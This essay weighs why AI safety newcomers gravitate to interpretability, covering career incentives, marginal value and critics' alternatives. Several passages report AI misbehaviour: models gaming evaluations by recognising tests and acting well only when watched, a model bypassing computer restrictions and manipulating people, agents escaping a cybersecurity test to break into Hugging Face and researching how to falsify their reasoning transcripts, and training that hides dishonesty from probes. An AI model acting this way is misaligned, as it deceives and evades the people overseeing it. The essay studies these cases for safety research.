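Interpretability also produces results that are easy to show off. One of Nanda's examples is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot in which researchers had turned up the internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. When someone asked it for a spaghetti and meatballs recipe, it ended the ingredient list with the bridge itself and a mile of Pacific beach. Nanda's point is that people who enjoyed the demonstration rarely asked whether an ordinary written instruction could have produced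 the same behaviour, though he suspects it couldn't quite have done so.

Social media makes this worse. Nanda assumes that 95% of readers never get past the first post in a thread, so the exciting result reaches far more people than the caveats. A newcomer who hears about interpretability this way might think it is more fascinating and more successful than it is. They would then be choosing it partly because of a mistaken belief about its impact, and an accurate account of the field's progress might change their mind.

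### An easy place to start

Nanda also gives more practical reasons. A beginner can start on interpretability with a free online notebook, outside any established team, whereas a lot of other research on large models takes more computing power. He calls the field shallow, meaning that there aren't many concepts to learn before reading the latest papers. It also has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control. He suggests that people struggling to get into any part of AI safety might benefit from learning some interpretability, because they will pick up technical skills.

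Someone who starts with interpretability for these reasons is acting sensibly, whether or not they find it beautiful. But they can become an interpretability researcher without ever comparing it with other work, by doing the best available tutorial, then a small follow-up project, and then applying to the mentor whose papers they have read. One reader of Segerie's essay went further and wrote that interpretability was almost the only thing junior researchers could productively work on. That was an exaggeration even in 2023, but the field may look that way to someone with a laptop and no mentor.

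This explanation is hard to separate completely from the appeal premise, because people who love a subject write tutorials about it. A newcomer who follows the best tutorial may be responding more to its author's fascination than to their own. If so, funders could redirect a fair number of newcomers by paying for equally good tutorials on other subjects, which would be much easier than changing what people find interesting.

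### Money and careers

The pseudonymous writer plex offers a less flattering explanation in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (October 2024). The space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, which plex connects to the fact that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes very similar technology to landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could tell themselves they were working on a great scientific endeavour, and plex wonders how much less enthusiastic they would have been without that story.

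Plex suspects that interpretability researchers are in a similar position. They believe they are making AI safer, but companies can use the same knowledge to find inefficiencies in their models and build better products. Commercial incentives would then steer idealistic people towards the kinds of safety work that companies find useful. Many training programmes add to the effect by preparing people for prestigious, well-paid jobs, which the programmes treat as a rough proxy for reducing risk. Plex also thinks that newcomers imitate people who look wealthy, confident and successful. Interpretability has more such people than the older style of safety research, which involves a lot of careful philosophy and mathematics by people who admit they don't know what they're doing.

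Commenters on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* pushed back a good deal on the commercial part of this argument. One said that interpretability had not yet made a major difference to what AI systems can do, and that the field was popular because it offered well-defined projects and quick feedback. This is close to Wentworth's account of why people stay with tractable problems. Another, who had talked to a fair number of people joining the field, concluded that interpretability was easier to understand than other safety work, had cleaner projects and seemed less weird to academics. Plex agreed that this was a large part of the explanation and might well be the main cause.

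Another comment made a more convincing case for the economic motive. It argued that interpretability is the branch of safety research that best prepares people to become ordinary machine-learning engineers. The commenter was "quite confident" that a non-trivial fraction of young researchers chose it partly for that reason. This argument only requires the skills to be useful in other jobs, whereas plex's requires interpretability itself to be commercially useful.

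The same commenter suspected that AI companies supported junior interpretability positions partly because some of the recruits would move on to commercial work. A sceptic doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind thought about hiring this way, but found it plausible that newcomers were keeping their options open. Someone else asked whether people who already liked machine-learning engineering were instead choosing the part of AI safety that most resembled it. Segerie's account of himself fits this last suggestion best, since he already had the skills and was looking for a way to use them.

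The commenters offered opinions, not data on newcomers' motives. The career explanation probably applies less to ARENA's participants than to other newcomers, because ARENA prefers applicants who seem likely to go into AI safety rather than general AI development. Still, a person can want both to reduce risk and to learn a skill that will earn them a living if they can't find a safety job.

### A shortage of alternatives

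Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, contradicted the appeal premise more directly. In a reply to Segerie, he argued that so many people work on interpretability mainly because they don't see equally promising alternatives. On this view, newcomers do consider impact, and they choose interpretability because they judge it the most promising option. Ngo himself called it the "clear best bet" for developing a more principled understanding of how AI systems work, but he agreed, based on Segerie's numbers, that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight.

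Segerie answered that he had listed several alternatives, including work on governance and on attacks against models. Ngo replied that he had listed them without arguing that they were valuable. This criticism is fair, and it suggests that newcomers may choose interpretability even after an honest attempt to compare impact, if they can easily find long, detailed arguments for it and only brief recommendations of everything else. Ngo thought the best remedy was for people to write clear, solid explanations of why other research was worth doing.

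His explanation is also open to doubt. People who find a subject fascinating may judge it important without noticing that the fascination has affected their judgement. The field has also changed since 2023. Newcomers can now find a developed case for AI control, for example, so a lack of visible alternatives should explain less of interpretability's popularity than it did then.

### Why counting people is not enough

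All of these explanations predict that a lot of newcomers will work on interpretability, so a high count can't show which is right. Suppose that a fraction f of the participants in a course choose interpretability because it fascinates them, and that everyone else picks at random from the projects the course has prepared them for. If interpretability makes up a fraction m of those projects, its share of the total will be

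f + (1 − f)m.

At the 2023 ARENA course the share was 14/16, or 87.5%. That is consistent with nobody being fascinated and interpretability making up 87.5% of the available projects. It is equally consistent with half the participants being fascinated and interpretability making up 75% of the projects, or with 80% being fascinated and interpretability making up 37.5%. Counting more people would measure the share more precisely but would not separate f, the fraction of participants who are fascinated, from m, the fraction of projects that are in interpretability.

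More detailed counts don't necessarily help explain newcomers' choices. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* groups the fellowship's summer 2026 applicants by the tracks they selected, such as "Empirical" and "Theory". Applicants who selected more than one track are counted in each. The numbers are useful for studying admissions, but a person who selected "Empirical" might have wanted to work on interpretability or evaluations, or might simply have wanted the best chance of a place.

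Intellectual appeal plausibly explains why some newcomers, including Nanda, chose interpretability, but nobody has shown that it explains why most of them did. There is much better evidence that interpretability is unusually popular. A critic who only wants newcomers to spread out more evenly doesn't need to know their motives, but one who blames nerd sniping does.

### What would settle it

The simplest way to find out would be to ask people why they chose interpretability before they start a course. No published survey seems to have done this. ARENA surveys its participants at the beginning and end of its programme, but its published results cover skills, confidence and satisfaction. They also report how far people felt they had met their goals, but don't break down what those goals were. Asking beforehand matters because a course can change what people want. In mid-2026, 18 of ARENA's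 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly during the programme.

Asking newcomers why they chose interpretability would probably not be enough. Applicants to a programme that selects for commitment to AI safety have a reason to mention impact instead of fun or salary, so the survey would have to be anonymous and separate from admissions. People may also be wrong about their own motives. A better survey would have them rate each research area separately for interest, importance, job prospects and ease of getting started, and then record which area they choose. The complaint describes someone who rates AI control as more important and interpretability as more interesting, and then chooses interpretability. A newcomer who rates interpretability as the most important area is making the same judgement as Ngo, whether or not that judgement is correct.

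To test the effect of exposure, a course could randomly vary which subject it teaches first, or which researchers speak, while offering the same number of mentors and ready-made projects in each area. If participants tended to choose final projects in the speakers' areas, the organiser's reply to Segerie would look right. If interpretability stayed far ahead under equal conditions, the premise that appeal drives the choice would look much stronger. The experiment would need about 90 people in each group, or roughly seven cohorts of ARENA's present size, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 30% in the share choosing interpretability.

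Another test is to see what happens when other subjects get equally good tutorials. ARENA ran a rough version of this in 2026, when it added exercises on AI control and a chapter on alignment science, which includes exercises on why models misbehave. Interpretability's share of the favourites then fell from 15 out of 29 to 9 out of 26, as the tutorial explanation would predict. But the gains went to reinforcement learning and the fundamentals, not the new material. Evaluations, the week that included the control exercises, fell from four votes to one. However, the published tally had no separate category for alignment science. ARENA had also expanded the interpretability week, and some participants got through only about half of its material, which may have lost it some votes.

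The mid-2026 participants seem to have had interests beyond interpretability. The subjects they most often requested for future courses included work with AI coding agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, oversight, and more on AI control. One participant asked whether ARENA should emphasize interpretability less because the industry's priorities were shifting, so at least one newcomer was paying attention to the job market.

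## Whether other safety work matters more

Newcomers who choose interpretability for its beauty, its tutorials or its job prospects have still made the right choice if one more person can do the most good there. Some critics think that person would do more good in other safety work. Defenders often answer by listing the field's achievements, but a field can achieve a lot and still have too many people.

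### One more person

The first people to enter a research area tend to take the most promising projects, and later arrivals choose from what is left. A simple way to model this is to assume that every doubling of an area's workforce adds the same amount of good. An area with n people then does k × ln(n) of good in total, where k stands for how important and tractable the area is, and one more person adds about k/n. Suppose that interpretability has 300 people and a k of 5, while AI control has 50 people and a k of 1. (These numbers are invented.)

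| | Interpretability | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Total good | 28.5 | 3.9 |
| Good per person | 0.095 | 0.078 |
| Good added by one more person | 0.017 | 0.020 |

Interpretability does about seven times as much good in total as AI control, and more per person, but the next newcomer would do about a fifth more good in AI control than in interpretability.

A headcount gives n but not k. Someone who knew only that interpretability had six times as many people could not tell which area to join, because if k were 7 instead of 5, interpretability would be the better choice for the next newcomer too. Segerie's participation figures from 2023 are also a poor guide to how crowded the field is now. He has since written that he is very happy that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good have diversified what they teach. It has also become harder to decide who counts as working on interpretability, since some teams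 with interpretability in their name now spend much of their time on other safety problems.

The model also assumes diminishing returns, which may be wrong for the most ambitious work. If a complete explanation of a large AI model would be very valuable and half an explanation worth little, extra people could matter more as the field got closer to finishing. Anyone who defends full reverse engineering this way also has to accept that most of the effort is wasted if the field never finishes.

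### Reaching the same goals without interpretability

In his 2023 critique, Segerie went through the uses that people had proposed for interpretability and concluded that, whatever someone wants to do with it, they can probably do it better without it.

One proposed use of interpretability was predicting what future systems will be able to do. Nanda had given the example of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a sequence it has already seen. Models acquire this ability suddenly during training. Segerie pointed out that researchers could detect the jump from outside, by periodically asking the model to copy a random string. By examining the model's internals, they learned only that the jump coincided with the appearance of induction heads. Similarly, researchers noticed the delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking before anyone explained it.

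Of the proposed uses of interpretability, Segerie took catching deception most seriously, and he thought it was the main reason people gave for doing interpretability. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones, a plan known as enumerative safety. Segerie thought this was doomed. A feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. Dangerous abilities such as hacking are also made of many individually harmless parts, and removing those parts would make the model much less useful.

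He also quoted an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that is harder to answer. A model might behave well only because it reasons that good behaviour benefits it while someone is watching. It would need no plan for betraying its operators until an opportunity arose, just as a factory cleaning robot needs no plan for what to do in a jungle. An inspector who searched the model for such a plan before then would find nothing, because the model would not have made one yet.

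This is a strong argument against using interpretability to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against using it to look for evidence of a fault. Nanda makes the same distinction in a remark quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), saying that interpretability may help to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". An inspection that can identify some dangerous models but cannot show that any model is safe may still be worth doing, provided that nobody is reassured when it finds nothing.

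Segerie also wanted people to try other ways of studying deception, such as building small models that deceive on purpose, checking a model's answers for consistency, or prompting it cleverly. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, the researchers would probably have done so with ordinary prompts.

In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he had become more hopeful that interpretability was feasible, and conceded that calling the detection of deception "out of reach" was a little too strong. He thought he had been too quick to dismiss directly manipulating a model's activations as a new form of prompting, and that he should have given more credit to scientific understanding for its own sake. He was also impressed that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, but he wanted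 to know whether the result would hold for a model that hadn't been trained to be harmful.

His priorities hardly changed. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that outperformed ordinary methods at a realistic task with some purpose beyond interpretability. The same review mentions a possible exception, a report that sparse autoencoders could steer a model on prompts so long that the model tended to ignore written instructions. The first major demonstrations of deception had come from observing models' behaviour. He thought the work he had recommended instead, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, had done more for safety.

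In the more hopeful part of this review, Segerie said he had changed his mind mainly because of sparse autoencoders. A few months later, they did worse than a plain linear probe at detecting harmful requests. His interest in probes looks better justified. In most of the later evidence, simple methods have tended to do well and ambitious ones poorly.

### Explaining a terabyte in a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who left interpretability out of his list of the field's unsolved problems, thinks the goal of interpretability is mistaken. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that neural networks are complex systems, like weather or brains, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but a person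 can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they suggest, nobody would have needed such a large model. Any summary will leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often occur.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support the argument with several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one kind of task, but those parts explained less of the model's performance when the team changed the task's format slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns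 from more than a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to put fewer resources into it. They also suspect that interpretability attracts people with "neat aesthetic tastes", which matches the complaint's premise that newcomers choose it for its intellectual appeal.

The argument about size is a good objection to seeking a complete account of a model, but most safety questions are narrower. A doctor can explain a patient's fever without describing every cell. Similarly, the question of whether a particular model has noticed that it is being tested may have a short answer, even if there is no short description of the whole model.

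Representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, is also closer to interpretability than their title suggests. The method, which Hendrycks helped develop, looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. This still means studying activations, so a newcomer who took the advice could keep most of their skills. One reader of the essay doubted that the two approaches were so separate. In a small language model trained on Marcus Aurelius, the reader's team had found that 13 of 15 individual features barely affected the model's predictions, while some groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. The team had found those groups with a sparse autoencoder, one of the tools that Hendrycks and Hiscott list among the failures.

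### The test that Claude recognised

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the best-known case for interpretability a month earlier. He wrote that working out what AI models are thinking seemed "a task of overriding importance", because so many of the risks come from not knowing. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. This would justify a large field, but a student could accept it and still not know whether the field needs them or whether a particular project would bring the scanner closer.

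An audit at Anthropic gives better evidence of practical value because it solved a problem that had stopped people from measuring a model's safety. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the company found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Successful training could have explained the drop, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it did. The company could therefore no longer tell from the score how the model would behave when it took a situation to be real.

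Anthropic's interpretability researchers looked at how Claude Sonnet 4.5 had changed during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's internal representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger. These representations were active when the model read emails that researchers had written to tempt it into blackmail.

The researchers then used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. If a is the list of activations at some layer and v is the direction that represents recognising a test, they replaced a with

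a − αv,

where α sets how strongly to suppress the idea. The model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some scenarios, misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the release, covers the effects both on "honeypot" scenarios, which offer the model a temptation, and on longer audits. Once the researchers had suppressed the recognition of tests, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%.

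Those figures come from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic with no obvious reason to favor it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda put the audit first among the case studies that had influenced his thinking.

The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The true rate could be higher, because the steering only partly removed the problem. Some of the misbehaviour may also have come from the steering itself, since adding or subtracting a direction can disturb a model in unintended ways. Even without an exact rate, the result showed the researchers that they could not take 0% at face value.

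Segerie could still ask whether Anthropic needed interpretability for this. A model's remarks about being tested can be read without interpretability tools, and evaluation researchers could respond by writing more realistic tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide to recent interpretability methods, calls less obvious tests the definitive solution to the same problem in a later model. Interpretability gave Anthropic a valuable, quick way to estimate the damage while its tests were out of date, but a newcomer who helped write better tests would have been working on the same problem.

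The method was also simple. It required one direction in the model's activations and a way to subtract it, but no explanation of how the model thinks or even how it recognises a test.

### What the tools did in 2026

Later audits of Claude models found more problems, but none as dramatic. Anthropic ran a probe for test recognition on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe indicated such recognition between 8 and 17% of the time. When researchers suppressed this recognition, the model became modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had affected its behaviour only modestly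 so far. The jump from 0% to 8%, cited alone, therefore creates too high an expectation of the technique.

The Mythos audit also showed that acting on feature labels can make a model's behavior worse. In some episodes the model had tried to get around restrictions on the computer it was using, and a sparse autoencoder showed active features for security risks and unsafe code. When researchers blocked those features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because its representation of security risk had been restraining it. Segerie's point about the gun feature applies here too, though in this case researchers discovered the problem by experiment.

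Other uses depended less on getting the labels exactly right. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos report, describes an automated system that monitored the model's features during training and flagged transcripts where one was unusually active. People could then read and judge those transcripts. The system found cases of manipulation, of bypassing security, and of rule-breaking during which a feature for guilt was active. This seems a good use for an imperfect tool, since people can rule out a false alarm with a few minutes of reading.

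Anthropic researchers have since found a way to describe a language model's activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both models get a greater reward when the rebuilt activations are closer to the originals, so the first model has to put useful information into the text.

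Researchers had also wanted a good match from sparse autoencoders, but there it turned out to be little evidence of usefulness. Kantamneni had helped to show that, and this time the team tested the method on a practical task by giving it to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The agents did better than those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This result fits the earlier contest at Anthropic, where the team with a sparse autoencoder easily found a hidden goal. The researchers also used the method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

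The descriptions can be wrong, however, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Astral Codex Ten points out that a language model tends to guess when it doesn't know, and that this one can't explain how it reached its answer. Reading the descriptions also doesn't teach anyone how a model thinks, so they don't advance the careful foundations Olah hopes for.

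Probes require fewer resources and are easier to check, but they are safer for monitoring a model than for training it, because training against a probe can ruin it. If developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty, while still rewarding it for tasks on which dishonesty helps, training may shift the model's representation of dishonesty to a pattern of activations that the probe doesn't detect, leaving the model dishonest.

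The investigation of the year's most serious incident used hardly any interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the word "interpretability" never appears in the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluator. The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents wrote down their reasoning. OpenAI said its existing system for monitoring such reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

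That seems to support Segerie, since a simpler method would have been enough and someone only had to switch it on. Henry draws the opposite lesson. The agents had researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of those it evaluated but could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. An agent can edit its transcript more easily than its activations.

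### Why written reasoning may not be enough

Monitoring written reasoning takes few resources and should come first, but developers may not be able to rely on it for long. In 2023 Segerie expected AI models to reason in English, so that people could follow most of their thinking, and in his later review he still thought this was probably right. The newest models fit that expectation less well. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, methods that read activations become more valuable and Segerie's rule of thumb becomes less reliable.

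This is a reason to work on monitoring in general, some of which doesn't involve interpretability. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new, researchers understand their limits poorly, and some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

### Two teams change direction

Lindsey also announced in the update that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding neural networks. The team now focuses on research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It works on monitoring and investigates why models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems.

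Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. A project now starts with a goal, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task, which gives measurable evidence of progress towards it. They judge a proxy task by whether succeeding at it would change a researcher's mind about how close the goal is, and a better fidelity score for a sparse autoencoder fails that test. Researchers then try the simplest method that might work, even if it involves no interpretability.

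They accepted exploratory projects driven by curiosity, as long as those projects regularly returned to something testable. They thought a project could be intellectually satisfying without being important, and that researchers needed some protection against getting absorbed in one. They said they would not call the new approach mechanistic interpretability, but didn't much care what anyone called it. They thought their skills would transfer to other safety problems, which suggests that time spent learning interpretability isn't wasted even if someone later leaves the field.

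Ngo doubted that anyone can foresee breakthroughs. He also objected that this way of choosing projects was part of a wider retreat, in which whole areas of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the central problem and settled for small reductions in risk. "Man, everyone sure seems to have given up," he wrote. He later said that he was mainly criticising other parts of the field, and that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than most of them. One reply was that some people do expect modest measures to reduce risk substantially, and that most progress happens that way.

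Ngo's objection is compatible with choosing by marginal value, because one more person might do the most good on a very ambitious project if hardly anyone else is attempting it. Now that two of the best-known teams have turned to nearer problems, full reverse engineering may be more neglected than it was in 2023. The DeepMind researchers did not want everyone to abandon it and said they couldn't rule out that it would work with enough time and money.

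Some people think interpretability's prospects are improving. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on early image models and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too soon. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses his team audited in the language model Qwen3-32B serve one main function, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. He now thinks poor tools and fixable design flaws made networks look more tangled than they are.

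The new figures are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on the threshold for counting weak responses. A reader of the work, testingthewaters (2026), adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods apply to their private models. Even if they do, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to know what the whole model will do. The premise that other safety work matters more is still stronger against full reverse engineering than against probes, steering and audits, but the case is less one-sided than it seemed in 2025.

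### What critics would rather newcomers did

Critics agree more about interpretability than about what should replace it. Segerie favours governance and outreach. He wants technical people to design audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, show the public and policymakers what deceptive models can do, and explain why alignment is difficult. In 2023 he suggested that two YouTube channels had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. He later said he would need numbers to be sure, but still suspected that a lack of agreement about the risks, not a lack of research, was the main bottleneck. He left interpretability and co-founded a French AI safety centre to work on this.

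His students engaged more with his rough introductions to interpretability than with carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions, so he put interpretability early in his seminar to "nerd-snipe" them. He said he was a little ashamed of this.

Wentworth wants capable people to attack the hard theoretical problems that others avoid. He would probably see much of Segerie's programme as more searching under the streetlight, since a demonstration or a benchmark is easy to finish and to show to funders. Ngo complained that most of the field was chasing the subgoal of writing a persuasive memo for politicians. Segerie might reply that the world is short of persuasive memos. They disagree about whether slowing and restricting AI can reduce the danger, or whether only a much better understanding of intelligence can, and evidence about sparse autoencoders will not settle that.

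Nanda's advice is less drastic. He would send people without a strong preference to more neglected kinds of empirical safety work, and he wants more of those who stay in interpretability to take the pragmatic approach. For many newcomers this would mean choosing a different project, perhaps with the same mentor.

These disagreements make the premise harder to act on. Suppose three critics each give interpretability a value of 1, their own favourite area 2.5, and each of the other two critics' favourites 0.2. All three would tell a newcomer to leave interpretability. But a newcomer who trusted them equally would value each alternative at (2.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.97, and would do slightly better to stay. Real critics agree more than these three do. Segerie and Nanda both see value in tests and monitoring, so a newcomer who wants to follow the critics' advice without deciding which of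 them is right could reasonably start there.

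## Whether newcomers are diverted or recruited

Interpretability diverts a newcomer from AI control or governance only if that person would otherwise have worked in one of those areas. This is true even if the critics are right that one more person would do more good there than in interpretability.

Some newcomers to interpretability are diverted, meaning they would be doing other safety work if interpretability had appealed to them less. Others are recruits, who would otherwise have gone into finance, physics or commercial software. A third group would have chosen interpretability after a careful comparison, because they think it matters most or are much better at it than at anything else. The appeal of interpretability doesn't change what these people work on, so they don't count for or against that appeal.

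It can be hard to tell whether someone was recruited or diverted, because the answer depends on how far back one looks. ARENA's participants have mostly settled on AI safety before they pick a final project, so one who then chooses interpretability over evaluations looks diverted. But if that person first heard of AI safety through a striking picture of the inside of a neural network, they might not have joined ARENA without interpretability. Someone who would have entered the field two years later anyway counts as a recruit only for those two years.

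### Bait

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that lots of people who otherwise wouldn't be doing safety work are now doing mechanistic interpretability, "potentially me included". In the same answer, he said that a bias towards one field leads to systematically bad allocation of resources. Both can be true because the people interpretability brings into safety needn't be the same people it draws away from other work. Even Nanda, who has had years to think about his own career, isn't sure whether he would be doing safety work without interpretability, so a survey that asks newcomers what they would otherwise have done will probably get a lot of guesses.

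Interpretability has also attracted established academics. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, according to which demand for advisors pushed some language-processing researchers to embrace the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These academics probably gave up little safety work, so they seem to have been recruited rather than diverted. It is less clear how much safety gained, because a researcher can relabel an existing project as interpretability without changing it. Transformer also reports complaints from the same academic field that interpretability trainees tend to reinvent existing methods, which would limit how much new recruits contribute.

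Segerie called interpretability a honeypot, but granted that it was very good at recruiting technical people. He objected only to people staying in the field when it wasn't their strong comparative advantage. This complaint is milder than the word "honeypot" suggests, which explains why he was willing to nerd-snipe his own students.

### How many recruits make up for one diverted person

Let n be the number of recruits and d the number of diverted people. Let v be the value of one more interpretability researcher, and a the value of the same person in the better alternative. Each recruit adds v, while each diverted person costs the difference between a and v. The net effect of interpretability's appeal is therefore

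n·v − d·(a − v),

and the gains and losses balance when

n/d = (a − v)/v.

One recruit makes up for one diverted person if the alternative is worth twice as much as interpretability work, but it takes four recruits if the alternative is worth five times as much.

The earlier calculation with fractions assumed that everyone was either diverted or recruited, but a real group may also include people who would have chosen interpretability anyway. In an invented group of 100 newcomers, 50 would have chosen it anyway, 30 are recruits and 20 are diverted. If the alternative is worth twice as much as interpretability work, the field gains 30v and loses 20v. If it is worth five times as much, the loss rises to 80v and the appeal does net harm. A critic who counted all 100 as diverted would greatly exaggerate the damage.

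This assumes that everyone stays where they start. Segerie wanted people to move on, and the sum changes a lot if they do. Suppose that a share s of both the recruits and the diverted people soon switch to the better alternative. The recruits who switch are now worth a instead of v, and the diverted people who switch cost nothing. The net effect becomes

n·(v + s(a − v)) − d·(1 − s)(a − v).

For the same hundred newcomers, this gives:

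| Share who switch | Net effect if a = 2v | Net effect if a = 5v |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10v | −50v |
| A quarter | +22.5v | 0 |
| Half | +35v | +50v |

So even someone who thinks the alternative is five times as valuable should welcome interpretability's appeal if half of these people soon switch to the alternative. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of that appeal because it leaves out the delay and effort involved in switching.

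### What the sum leaves out

The formula gives no value to whatever the recruits would have done outside AI safety. If a recruit gives up a career in medical research, the world loses the research they would have done. But someone who leaves a job making AI systems more powerful might reduce risk just by leaving, which is presumably why Segerie joked about nerd-sniping senior researchers at AI companies into interpretability. Recruitment can also increase risk, if someone learns interpretability and then uses the skills to build more powerful systems.

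It also leaves out people who never get in, such as the rejected MATS applicants Segerie worried about. If they give up on AI safety, the loss is the full value of the work they would have done. In the example where the alternative is worth twice as much, five such people would cancel the net gain of 10v.

Rejection is common. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. If one in a hundred of the rejected applicants gave up on the field, it would lose about 21 people. That figure is only an illustration, and it covers every subject MATS offers. Programmes in AI control would also reject people if the subject were as popular as interpretability, so only the extra rejections caused by interpretability's appeal count against it.

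The values v and a also depend on what would have happened otherwise. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) points out that putting someone in a job makes the field bigger only if they would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. A recruit who beats an equally able candidate to an interpretability job adds very little. By the same reasoning, AI control loses very little when someone is diverted if a person just as good takes their place. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and the view that the field is mainly short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, both the benefit of recruiting a junior researcher and the loss from diverting one may be smaller than either side supposes.

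### Counting recruits

Nobody has measured n or d for interpretability. The closest evidence is an estimate of how many people one training programme brought into AI safety as a whole.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, looked up the later careers of 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. Arb settled on an estimate of 5 to 10%.

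The uncertainty is wider than that range. Arb also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 replied. Four called the camp pivotal, while eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. The rate is 1.6% if nobody who didn't reply was a recruit, and 20.8% if all 21 of the newly published people were recruits.

The larger problem for the dispute about interpretability is that Arb was asking about the effect of the camp. Suppose a student becomes fascinated by interpretability, joins the camp because of it and later becomes a safety researcher. Arb would rightly say that this person was already interested, and might not credit the camp with recruiting them, even though interpretability did recruit them. The camp's figure could therefore be well below the share of people who entered the field because of interpretability's appeal, and it doesn't show how many were diverted.

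Other programmes have published even less. Thomas-Walters audited 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Programmes that mention what would have happened without them rely on what participants believe. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway, and so attributes the programme's good results partly to whom it admits.

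Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers quickly, not to be the sole reason anyone gets hired. In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. This is a reasonable defence of MATS. It also suggests that dividing people into recruits and everyone else is too crude, since much of the benefit may come from people who would have entered the field later without it.

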